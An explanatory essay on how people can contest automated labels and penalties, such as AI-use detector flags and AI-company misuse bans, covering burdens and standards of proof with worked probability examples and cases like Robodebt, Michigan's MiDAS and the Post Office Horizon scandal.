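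**Wrong input values.** Some people told the Oversight Board that strangers had taken over their accounts before Meta closed them. Suppose an AI company bans an account after 40 requests for attack code in one night, because its classifier gives the account a score of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.9. Login records show that 36 of the requests came from a device the owner had never used, and when the company reruns the classifier on the other four, the score is 0.2. The company should reverse the ban, because it could defend it only by arguing that its own classifier is unreliable.

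To make this argument, the customer needs the conversations behind the flag and a way to test corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people run a limited number of changed inputs through the model.

Evidence that the software ignored can override its score. Suppose a university accuses students when the probability of AI use is above 80%, and 90 of every 100 essays with a certain score come from AI. It accuses all 100 students, including ten innocent ones. Now suppose eight of the ten innocent students have a detailed version history of their essay, and nine of the 90 others have faked one. Of the 17 students with a history, nine used AI, which is 53%. That is below the university's threshold, so it should drop the accusations against those 17 students.

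Accepting the histories clears eight innocent students and nine guilty ones. Total mistakes rise from ten, all false accusations, to 11, made up of two false accusations and nine missed cheats. The total can rise despite the paper's theorem that decisions based on more evidence contain no more errors on average, because the proof works only if a false accusation and a missed cheat count equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A university that insists on 80% is treating a false accusation as four times as bad as a miss. Weighted that way, the total falls from 40 to 17, so the argument for considering the extra evidence still holds.

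### When a counterfactual is enough to start a review

Huang and Grote (August 2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find more use for counterfactuals, partly because they require evidence strong enough only to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. They also count discrimination as a ground for contesting a decision, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside.

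Their clearest case is discrimination. If a model rejected a job applicant but would have accepted the same application from a white candidate, that is a good reason to demand a review, even if extra work experience would also have changed the result. A second use is to show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit one person. In their example, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the reasoning fails for him.

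The cybersecurity recruiter banned by OpenAI could have used a counterfactual this way. If the recruiter had learned that the account would not have been banned without the phrase "penetration testing", they could have replied that the phrase came from applicants' résumés. That wouldn't prove the ban wrong, but it would be a good reason for someone to read the conversations.

Counterfactuals are much less useful for finding wrong data. A mortgage applicant whose file shows the wrong debts will notice the mistake only if the bank happens to pick a counterfactual about debt. Showing her the file is simpler and doesn't depend on which counterfactual the bank picks.

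Many counterfactuals are also true of any one decision, so an organisation can pick one that reveals nothing embarrassing. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, because ten suspect features can be changed in 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of queries, with help from case workers who know the system. They acknowledge that this costs money and could help people manipulate the model, especially people who are already privileged.

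### Five ways a challenge can fail

In March 2026 Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, published a list of the points at which a challenge to a software decision can break down:

1. Opacity: the person doesn't know why the organisation made the decision.
2. Explanation without evidence: the person has a reason but can't check it.
3. Evidence without a forum: the person can show a mistake but has nobody to show it to.
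4. A forum without standards: reviewers hear the appeal but can decide it however they like.
5. Standards without remedies: the person wins and nothing changes.

Stewart argues that law and research have concentrated on opacity and given too little attention to explanations that come without evidence. A person told that their risk score was 0.73 knows the reason for the decision but can't check the calculation, compare similar cases or test a correction.

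Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about software decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who obtained none won one of 11 (9%). Four of those 11 cases involved a detailed explanation, and all four failed.

The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and people may drop a case when the evidence goes against them. Stewart acknowledges these problems and calls the finding diagnostic rather than causal. The coding is another weakness, because one researcher did it alone. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access to evidence if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and none if their claims were general, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was.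 Fairness is a stronger argument for access than the statistics, since people can't answer evidence they haven't seen.

### Whether disclosure teaches people to evade detection

The main objection to telling people more is that some of them are guilty and will use what they learn to avoid detection. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) provides experimental support for this objection. Participants edited texts to change a classifier's output. No explanation clearly helped them predict that output, but people who had seen which words carried the most weight in a simpler imitation of the classifier became significantly better at manipulating the classifier itself. Disclosing such signals can therefore help an evader more than it helps an honest person understand a verdict.

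A notice can describe the conduct without revealing the signals that flagged it, as the good notice above does. Someone who asked a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network already knows what they asked. The notice does reveal which conversations the chatbot's provider noticed. But an abuser who runs 20 accounts with different wording can learn nearly as much by seeing which ones get banned, so withholding the reasons protects less than it seems to.

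Withholding explanations also harms innocent people. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a company that explained none of its flags would leave about five innocent people unable to contest their flags for every abuser it kept uninformed.

A second reply is to give the fuller evidence to an independent reviewer, who can test it without passing the signals on. Stewart recommends something like this for fraud and abuse detection, using licensed representatives or regulators, and suggests delaying some disclosures until they would no longer help an evader. For most other decisions, Stewart would let people run up to 50 altered inputs themselves, arguing that 50 queries can't reveal a complex model's whole decision rule. They can't, but an evader needs only one input that gets through. If each rewording has a 10% chance of passing, someone with 50 tries has a 99.5% chance of success.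 A company that bans hackers shouldn't offer that kind of testing directly to users.

A third reply is to give more detail when the penalty is heavier. A chatbot that refuses one request can say which rule it applied. A company that permanently closes an account and keeps the customer's money should identify the conversations that led to the ban and let the customer see them. A university that may expel a student should hand over the detector's full report. The objection that details help people evade detection is weak for AI-use flags, because anyone can already run an essay through several commercial detectors, as Orion Newby's parents did, and humanizer tools exist to defeat them.

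The objection is strong when the abusers are organised, can open new accounts easily and could do serious harm by succeeding once, or when a notice would warn someone under police investigation. Sometimes describing the evidence also reveals the detection method, as when a company closes an account because it shares a payment card or a device with known fraudsters. The company can still state the label, the rule, the effect and how to appeal, but the customer can't properly answer a link they know nothing about, so someone independent has to check it for them.

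## Deciding who must prove what

Some cases stay doubtful after both sides have seen all the evidence. A student may have no drafts while the university has only an AI-detector score, or an AI company may not know who owns the television its customer was taking apart. In such cases, the burden of proof determines which side loses, and the standard of proof sets how probable the accusation must be before the decider may treat it as true.

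Together they fix the probability of guilt above which a penalty follows:

| Who must prove their case | Standard | Penalty if guilt is more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | 90% | 90% |
| Accuser | More likely than not | 50% |
| Accused | More likely than not | 50% |
| Accused | 90% | 10% |

A student who is 65% likely to have cheated is cleared under the first row and loses the case under the other three. The two middle rows give different results only in an exact tie. Even so, when a university uses the balance of probabilities (the legal term for "more likely than not"), the burden of proof matters a great deal in practice, because it decides who has to find evidence and what happens to people who never reply.

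### How probable guilt must be

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, given all the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of penalising an innocent person and C2 the cost of releasing a guilty one. A penalty is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C1. A release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC2. The penalty is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)C1 < pC2, which rearranges to:

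p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly penalizing someone is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing them, a penalty requires at least a 90% probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it requires 50%. An expulsion needs more proof than a request to rewrite one essay, even when the accusation is the same, because a wrong expulsion does more harm.

The formula gives bad answers when the organisation counts only its own losses. Suppose a wrong ban costs an AI company $240 in subscription fees, and leaving an abuser in place costs it $10,000. Its threshold is 240/10,240, so it would ban anyone with more than about a 2% chance of guilt. If the customer also loses $5,000 of work and the company counts that, the threshold rises to 34%. Where leaving an abuser in place could lead to deaths, a low threshold may be right even after counting the customer's losses, but the company can look for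 a milder measure, such as blocking one kind of request, so that mistakes do less harm.

An organisation can also investigate further. Suppose missing a cheat counts as one unit of harm and a wrong penalty counts as nine. For the student who is 65% likely to have cheated, the expected harm is 0.65 units if the university releases them and about 3.2 units if it penalises them. If missing a cheat is as bad as losing ten hours of staff time, the university should be willing to spend up to six and a half hours on an inquiry that would settle the matter.

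But probability can't be the whole test. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet it would be outrageous for a court to make one of them pay on that basis. Similarly, if 92% of a class used AI, each student's probability of having used it would exceed the 90% threshold before anyone had read their work. A fair rule therefore also requires evidence about the particular person that would probably have looked different if they were innocent.

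### What one flag adds

A detector's flag is evidence of that kind, and the likelihood ratio measures its strength. The ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The detector in the earlier essay example flagged 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90.

The odds that a flagged essay is AI-written are the base rate, expressed as odds, multiplied by the ratio. If 10% of essays are AI-written, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only 2% are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 90 to 49, a probability of 65%. With this detector, a flag alone meets a 90% standard only if more than about 9% of essays are AI-written.

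Now suppose the university in the 2% case asks the student about the essay, and the student can't explain its argument. If half of the students who used AI fail to explain their essays, compared with a tenth of those who didn't, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds of guilt rise from 90:49 to about 9:1, a probability of 90%. Evidence that innocent people produce more often than guilty ones has a ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds of guilt.

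These calculations are only as accurate as the error rates used, which should be the rates for writers like the accused. If a student's natural style makes a false flag ten times as likely as for the average student, the ratio falls from 90 to 9. At a 10% base rate, a flag then raises the probability of guilt to only 50%.

### Why a second detector adds little

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among innocent people and among guilty ones. A panel that ignores this condition might run a second detector with the same error rates, multiply 90 by 90 and conclude that a student in the 2% case is 99.4% likely to be guilty.

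But detectors trained on similar texts make many of the same mistakes, so the weight of a second flag depends on how often the second detector flags essays that the first has already flagged. Suppose that, among those essays, it flags 95% of the AI-written ones and 40% of the human ones. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and raises the probability that the essay is AI-written from 65% to 81%. If the second detector were a copy of the first, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 65%.

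Schnell reports that in the 2023 test on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three at most. Those detectors are old, but it is still a mistake to multiply detectors' error rates as if their errors were independent, so an interview or a login record is more useful to a panel than another detector score.

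### Who should carry the burden

The oldest answer is that the accuser must always prove the case. The best argument for this rule is that it gives the organisation a reason to avoid mistakes. A detector can check an essay in seconds, while an innocent student may spend days responding to the result. If the accused must prove their innocence, false flags do almost no harm to the organisation, so it has little reason to buy better software or raise its threshold. Innocent people also have no warning that they will need evidence. But when the accuser must prove everything, guilty people learn to say nothing. For AI-use flags, where the text alone can't show how it was written, a strict version of this rule could make a ban on AI nearly unenforceable.

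Others would shift the burden to the accused once a reliable flag exists. The accused person knows how the work was made and can often explain it quickly, so asking them to do so seems reasonable. American employment law shifts only part of the burden. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), if a job applicant shows certain basic facts suggesting discrimination, the employer must give a reason for the rejection, but the applicant must still persuade the court. A university could likewise require a flagged student to explain how they wrote the essay, without requiring them to prove it.

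How reliable a flag is depends on the base rate, the share of the class that uses AI. With the detector above, a flagged student in a class with a 2% base rate still has a 35% chance of being innocent. The base rate also affects how much evidence the student needs to answer the flag. At 10%, the flag raises the odds that the student used AI to 10 to 1, and evidence only slightly in the student's favour brings them below a 90% standard of proof, which is 9 to 1. If half the class uses AI, the odds are 90 to 1, and the student needs evidence that is at most a tenth as likely if they used AI as if they didn't.

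The burden of proof can also go to whichever side has better access to the evidence. This suits misuse flags, because the AI company holds the logs. The American rule that a credit bureau must delete what it can't verify works similarly. One person can't always see the relevant evidence. In one of the cases Stewart collected, the American employment regulator compared results across many applications to show that a tutoring company's software was rejecting older applicants. No applicant could have shown this from one rejection letter.

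If the side with better access to the evidence always had to prove the case, students would bear the burden for AI-use flags, since they hold any drafts. An organisation could also escape the burden by deleting its records. Each side should therefore have to hand over what it holds, but the accuser should keep the burden of persuading the decider throughout and lose if doubt remains. A missing record should count against a side only if that side had a duty to keep it. An AI company that promises to store flagged conversations and then loses them should lose the case, but missing drafts should not count against a student whose university never asked anyone to save them.

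### Proving that one did not use AI

Accused writers find it hard to prove their innocence because they have to prove that something never happened. A person can show that they wrote a paragraph by finding the notebook it came from, but no document shows that they never opened a chatbot. The history of one account doesn't help much, since they could have used any of dozens of other services or borrowed a phone.

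Schnell describes AI detection as an attempt to work backwards from finished words to the process that produced them. A defendant who tries to prove how they wrote a text faces the same difficulty. Records made during writing are better evidence, but a digital signature can show only that nobody altered a record afterwards, not that the record is complete or true. Even a complete record of keystrokes can come from someone retyping a chatbot's answer.

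The accusation may also be too vague to answer. "AI-written" could mean that a machine supplied the first draft, the argument, or some or most of the words. Schnell separates four claims that a detector's user can easily confuse: the text resembles AI output, it came from an AI, this student used AI, and this student broke the rules. Each claim needs its own support. A student who had a chatbot correct the grammar might truthfully admit the third claim and deny the fourth, if the course allows that.

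That gives the university something it can reasonably prove. It should say what it believes the student did and which rule forbids it, and show why innocent explanations are unlikely. The student should only have to make one of those explanations plausible, not rule out every way of cheating. Having no drafts is weak evidence against the student. If 30% of honest students and 70% of those who used AI have no drafts, having none has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. That would raise the probability that the student in the 2% case used AI from 65% to 81%, still short of a 90% standard.

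### How much procedure a label deserves

A heavy burden and a high standard of proof take time to meet, so holding a hearing over every AI label on a holiday photo would be impractical. American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, after reviewing a questionnaire and reports from his doctors, officials decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

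The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that disability decisions rested mostly on standard medical reports, that people on disability benefits were usually less desperate than those on welfare, and that he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home and furniture. The two sides had offered reversal rates of 3.3% of all decisions and 58.6% of decisions appealed to a hearing, and the Court remarked that such statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

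Courts can use the same factors to set the standard of proof. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court used them to hold that a state must prove neglect by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", before it can permanently end parents' rights over a child. Private companies don't owe anyone constitutional due process, but the factors are a sensible checklist for them too.

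Suppose a platform labels 100,000 posts a day as "made with AI" and 5% of the labels are wrong. For most users the harm is small. If employees spent two minutes checking each label before it appeared, they would work 40 minutes for every wrong label they caught. If the platform instead let users dispute labels, and half of the wrongly labelled users and 5% of the rightly labelled ones did so, employees would check 7,250 posts and spend about six minutes for each wrong label they found. Letting users dispute labels is clearly the better safeguard, though an illustrator who sells handmade work has more at stake and deserves a faster and fuller answer.

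The result is different for bans. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the classifier flagged 5,945 and was wrong about 4,995 of them. Checking each flagged account for ten minutes before closing any would take about 12 minutes of work per innocent customer, which is small compared with the harm a ban does to most of them. The Court's reason for letting Eldridge wait is also weaker here, because a company can refund unused credit but can't undo a missed deadline. So a company should normally check first and carry the burden of proof, and close accounts immediately only when delay is dangerous.

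Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation had upset this kind of balancing. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the software, leading to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Having an expert inspect such software seems far too expensive if a court considers only one person's food stamps, so Citron argued that courts should weigh the cost against the benefit to everyone affected by the same faulty rule.

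Citron also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. She wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on the computer's result. Requiring this explanation stops officers from treating a score as proof without justifying it. Two governments later built systems with the weakness she described.

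### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits according to what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain, under a new system that the public came to call Robodebt. If they didn't, or couldn't produce old payslips, the system often divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

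Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would average their income to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when they earned nothing, and demand money back. The annual figure was accurate, but the average was wrongly treated as evidence of what they earned in particular fortnights.

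Before Robodebt, officials usually investigated a mismatch themselves, and they had legal powers to get records from employers. The new system left that work to people on benefits, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. The number of these checks grew from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't establish a debt. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings. The government didn't appeal them, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

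In November 2019, the Australian government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had been told to repay about A$2,750. The court's orders declared that officials had no evidence that could show she owed the money. Amato didn't have to prove what she had earned. The government stopped raising debts based on income averages alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds.

In June 2021, a federal judge approved the settlement of a class action and found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It reported in July 2023 that the debt-recovery scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September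 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it compared what claimants and employers had reported, and it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. Michigan went further than Australia by treating a mismatch as a sign of fraud.

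MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could treat that as proof of dishonest intent and automatically find that they had committed fraud, even if they had never seen the questionnaire.

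The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The reasoning behind the threshold formula implies that the state should have needed very strong proof to impose such a severe penalty.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. Some of the people cleared may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but that isn't fraud. In a fuller count, 85% of some 40,000 automatic findings were wrong. Among about 22,600 cases that involved an employee, 44% were still wrong, so human involvement helped but did not make the findings reliable.

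Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Claimants sued the state for taking their property without due process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

The successful cases against both systems depended on what the government had to show before it took people's money, not on claimants out-arguing the programmers. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems and advise challengers to argue about procedural rights, not only technical faults. They also found that organisations under challenge use concessions and delay to limit their accountability, much as Australia accepted individual tribunal losses and kept the scheme running. The study covers only well-documented, high-impact cases, so it can't show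 how often such arguments succeed.

### The presumption that computers work

A legal rule can shift the burden of proof without mentioning the accused. Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

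According to Mason, in *the presumption that computers are reliable*, it should in principle take little to rebut the presumption, and the side relying on the computer must then prove that it worked. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the necessary evidence. A defendant therefore has to find a fault in a system that someone else controls before the prosecution must prove that it worked.

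The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, recorded shortfalls in branches whose managers, called subpostmasters, had taken no money. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. A sudden increase in dishonesty was only one possible explanation. The Law Commission's reasoning failed here because a false shortfall looked just like a theft, so Horizon's errors weren't obvious.

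Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, blamed Horizon for the shortfall in her accounts, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for its records before her trial in 2010. The Post Office didn't disclose the faults it knew about. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison, and she served about four and a half. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction along with 38 others. It held that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. On 24 May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk.

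Incomplete disclosure was also a cause, since full disclosure would have given many defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption. The presumption itself discourages disclosure, because an organisation that never has to prove its software sound has less reason to look for faults or reveal them. Not every subpostmaster's case depended on the presumption, however. In 2007 Lee Castleton lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000 because the judge held that, having signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He then faced costs of more than £300,000.

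Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed abolishing the presumption and requiring courts to be satisfied that contested computer evidence was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment the same day, after the minister indicated a preference for changing the rules of criminal procedure instead. In the same debate, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty system that preceded Horizon.

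Those rule changes look narrow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The hearsay amendments aim to make lawyers comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One condition requires proof that the information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but the same section expressly preserves the presumption that the machine was properly set. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which took effect on 5 October, did not include these amendments or otherwise change the part on hearsay.

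The committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. This is a serious worry because nearly every prosecution now includes phone records or messages. Baroness Kidron, in a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces, answered that evidence so widespread could hardly be left above the law. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, cited the minister's own letter, which described stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and observed that courts there still function. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, predicts in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that lawyers would soon settle on a routine form of proof and that the cost would fall.

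In the United States, a proposed federal Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the reliability test that applies to expert witnesses. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now and promised to study a revised draft further.

A workable reform for England would treat evidence that software has specifically generated differently from general digital evidence, such as text messages. When the government asked for views in 2025, it suggested that the law might need this distinction. A court could then readily accept the time on a text message but still require error rates for a program that infers guilt. An AI-use score or a "cyber abuse" flag should get the stricter treatment, because each is an estimate that nobody can confirm by looking at it.

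## Running the review

When someone contests a label, a person with the power to reverse it has to decide the case again. That reviewer uses the burden and standard of proof to decide what to do if doubt remains. The organisation also has to decide how a case reaches the reviewer, what the reviewer sees, and whether the penalty applies during the review.

### What the research frameworks settle

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort contest procedures along two axes. One is how much the law fixes in advance. A contestation rule sets out details such as the deadline for complaining, while a contestation standard says only that people may contest and leaves the details to whoever runs the procedure. The other axis is whether the law merely sets up a process or also says what counts as a wrong decision. Together they give four types, each with an existing example:

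| | Sets up a process only | Also says what counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | US copyright law on removing material from websites | US law on disputed credit card charges |
| Details left open | Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

A cardholder who spots a wrong charge has 60 days from the statement to write to the card company. The company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and the law lists which errors qualify. When software closes someone's account in Europe, that person knows only that they may contest the decision.

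A university or AI company faces the same choice when it writes its own procedure. It does better to set deadlines and decide what happens to pending penalties in advance, because someone who has been flagged or banned needs to know these things at once. But it does better to leave open what evidence is allowed, since nobody can list every way someone might show their innocence. The four types don't cover who should review a case or what that person should look at.

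*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) starts earlier, when the system is being built. It groups advice from 19 papers into five features and six practices. The features are limits on what the software can do alone, controls that let staff override it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system. The practices are setting limits before development starts, debating the design with affected people, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, teaching people the system's weaknesses, and oversight by outside bodies. A university following this advice would consult students before buying a detector and reconsider the detector's threshold in light of successful appeals.

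Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested their framework and that it gives no directions for use. Under the framework, appeals should be clear, affordable and efficient, but it sets no number of days or reviewers. They also assume that human intervention isn't very urgent, so the framework doesn't help decide whether a ban should wait for an appeal.

Later work has looked more closely at the people who contest decisions. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people about software that detects illegal holiday rentals. The interviews also form part of Yurrita Semperena's dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), which concludes that contesting is cooperative work and that people's ability to do it depends on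 their dealings with officials and support from others. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which draws on years spent alongside developers of police software in Germany, argues that researchers have concentrated on system features and neglected people's motives for objecting and the culture of the organisation that hears their objections. An appeal form is of little use if staff are embarrassed by every reversal.

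### Who may appeal, by when and with what

The labelled person must be able to appeal, but many won't manage it alone. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with marginalised applicants for public services in the United States and India. Applicants needed an explanation of a refusal, but that was not enough, because some feared the consequences of complaining or lacked legal knowledge. A procedure should therefore accept appeals from a representative, such as a relative, lawyer or student adviser, after a simple check that the labelled person agreed to be represented.

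The review should also accept appeals from groups. Suppose an update to a detector wrongly flags 500 essays that quote the same set text. Reviewing them separately at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, and different reviewers might reach different answers. One 40-hour inquiry into the update could settle them all. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeal cases so that people can find others in the same position.

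A deadline should run from the day the person receives the notice. Michigan gave people ten days to answer a questionnaire that was often sent to an account they no longer checked. Thirty days, with an exception for people with a good reason for being late, would do little harm to a university or a company. The organisation also has to keep the evidence for at least as long as it accepts appeals. If an AI company accepts appeals for 90 days but deletes the conversations after 30, its reviewer won't be able to read them in later cases. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, a checklist for platforms, asks companies to publish their time limits and to say when they don't permit appeals.

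The person should be able to submit anything relevant to the rule, including information the software didn't use. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". Software may estimate this from a handful of factors, but an applicant must be free to prove it in other ways. Similarly, a student accused of not doing their own work should have to answer that accusation, not bring a detector's score below 20%.

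Many appeals also challenge more than the facts. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios) examines appeals that people wrote in an experiment on content moderation. Some disputed the decision, while others objected to the goal of moderation, the use of software or inconsistent treatment. A reviewer can't change the company's rules during a case, but can pass such objections to the people who write the rules. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for moderation staff, notes that appeals show how well users understand a platform's policies. A form with only tick boxes wouldn't capture that information.

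### Who decides, and whether they see the score

Reviewers need to be independent and able to reverse the decision. They also need information the software didn't have, since a person who sees only the score can add little to it. If a manager counts closed cases per hour, reviewers will tend to reject appeals, because upholding a decision usually takes less explanation than reversing one.

Even skilled reviewers often defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

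People do sometimes resist a bad score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child abuse hotline in the United States where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the radiologists, they also had information from the caller and from official records. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this information explains the results, but the comparison fits the advice to give reviewers evidence beyond the score.

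One remedy is to show reviewers the score last. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. So this order makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

Hiding the score altogether would discard evidence. In the class where 2% of essays are AI-written and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, a reviewer first reads the student's drafts and judges that an honest student would be three times as likely to produce them as one who used AI. The reviewer then takes the flag into account. The flag alone would give odds of 90 to 49 that the student used AI, and the drafts reduce these to 30 to 49, a probability of 38%. If the reviewer had seen the flag first and dismissed the same drafts as neutral,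 the probability would have been 65%.

An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing in cases with known answers. If they reverse 60 of 100 wrong labels when they see the score first and 80 of 100 when they see it last, the organisation knows to show it last. The test should also include correct labels, or it would reward reviewers who reverse everything.

### Software as the reviewer

Software could take over part of the reviewer's job. Alfrink and colleagues describe a second automated system, run by an outside organisation, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person. This helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. If an AI company used the model behind its classifier to review appeals as well, it would mostly repeat the original decision.

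Current chatbots can argue about whether a decision is justified, which greatly weakens the older objection to automated review that software can only say how it reached a decision. But there is still nobody answerable for a refusal that no person has considered, and an abuser can try many versions of an appeal until one persuades the software.

A cautious design would let software grant some appeals but leave every refusal to a person. Suppose software can safely grant 30% of 100,000 appeals because a login record or a quoted rule plainly settles them. At 20 minutes each, that would save 10,000 hours of staff time. The company would still need to audit a sample of the cleared accounts, because abusers would soon learn which appeals succeed.

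### How people judge appeals

Offering an appeal doesn't always make a process seem fairer. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large online experiment comparing several forms of appeal with having none. None of the forms made people feel more in control or rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held design workshops with people from communities that had had trouble with moderation. Participants wanted better communication, more compassion and people like themselves represented in the process.

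Yurrita, Draws and colleagues got a more positive result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed each of 267 people one of 24 versions of a story in which a bank rejects Kim's loan application. In some versions, Kim could not appeal. In others, Kim could submit new information and have the same system reconsider, or ask a new person to decide afresh.

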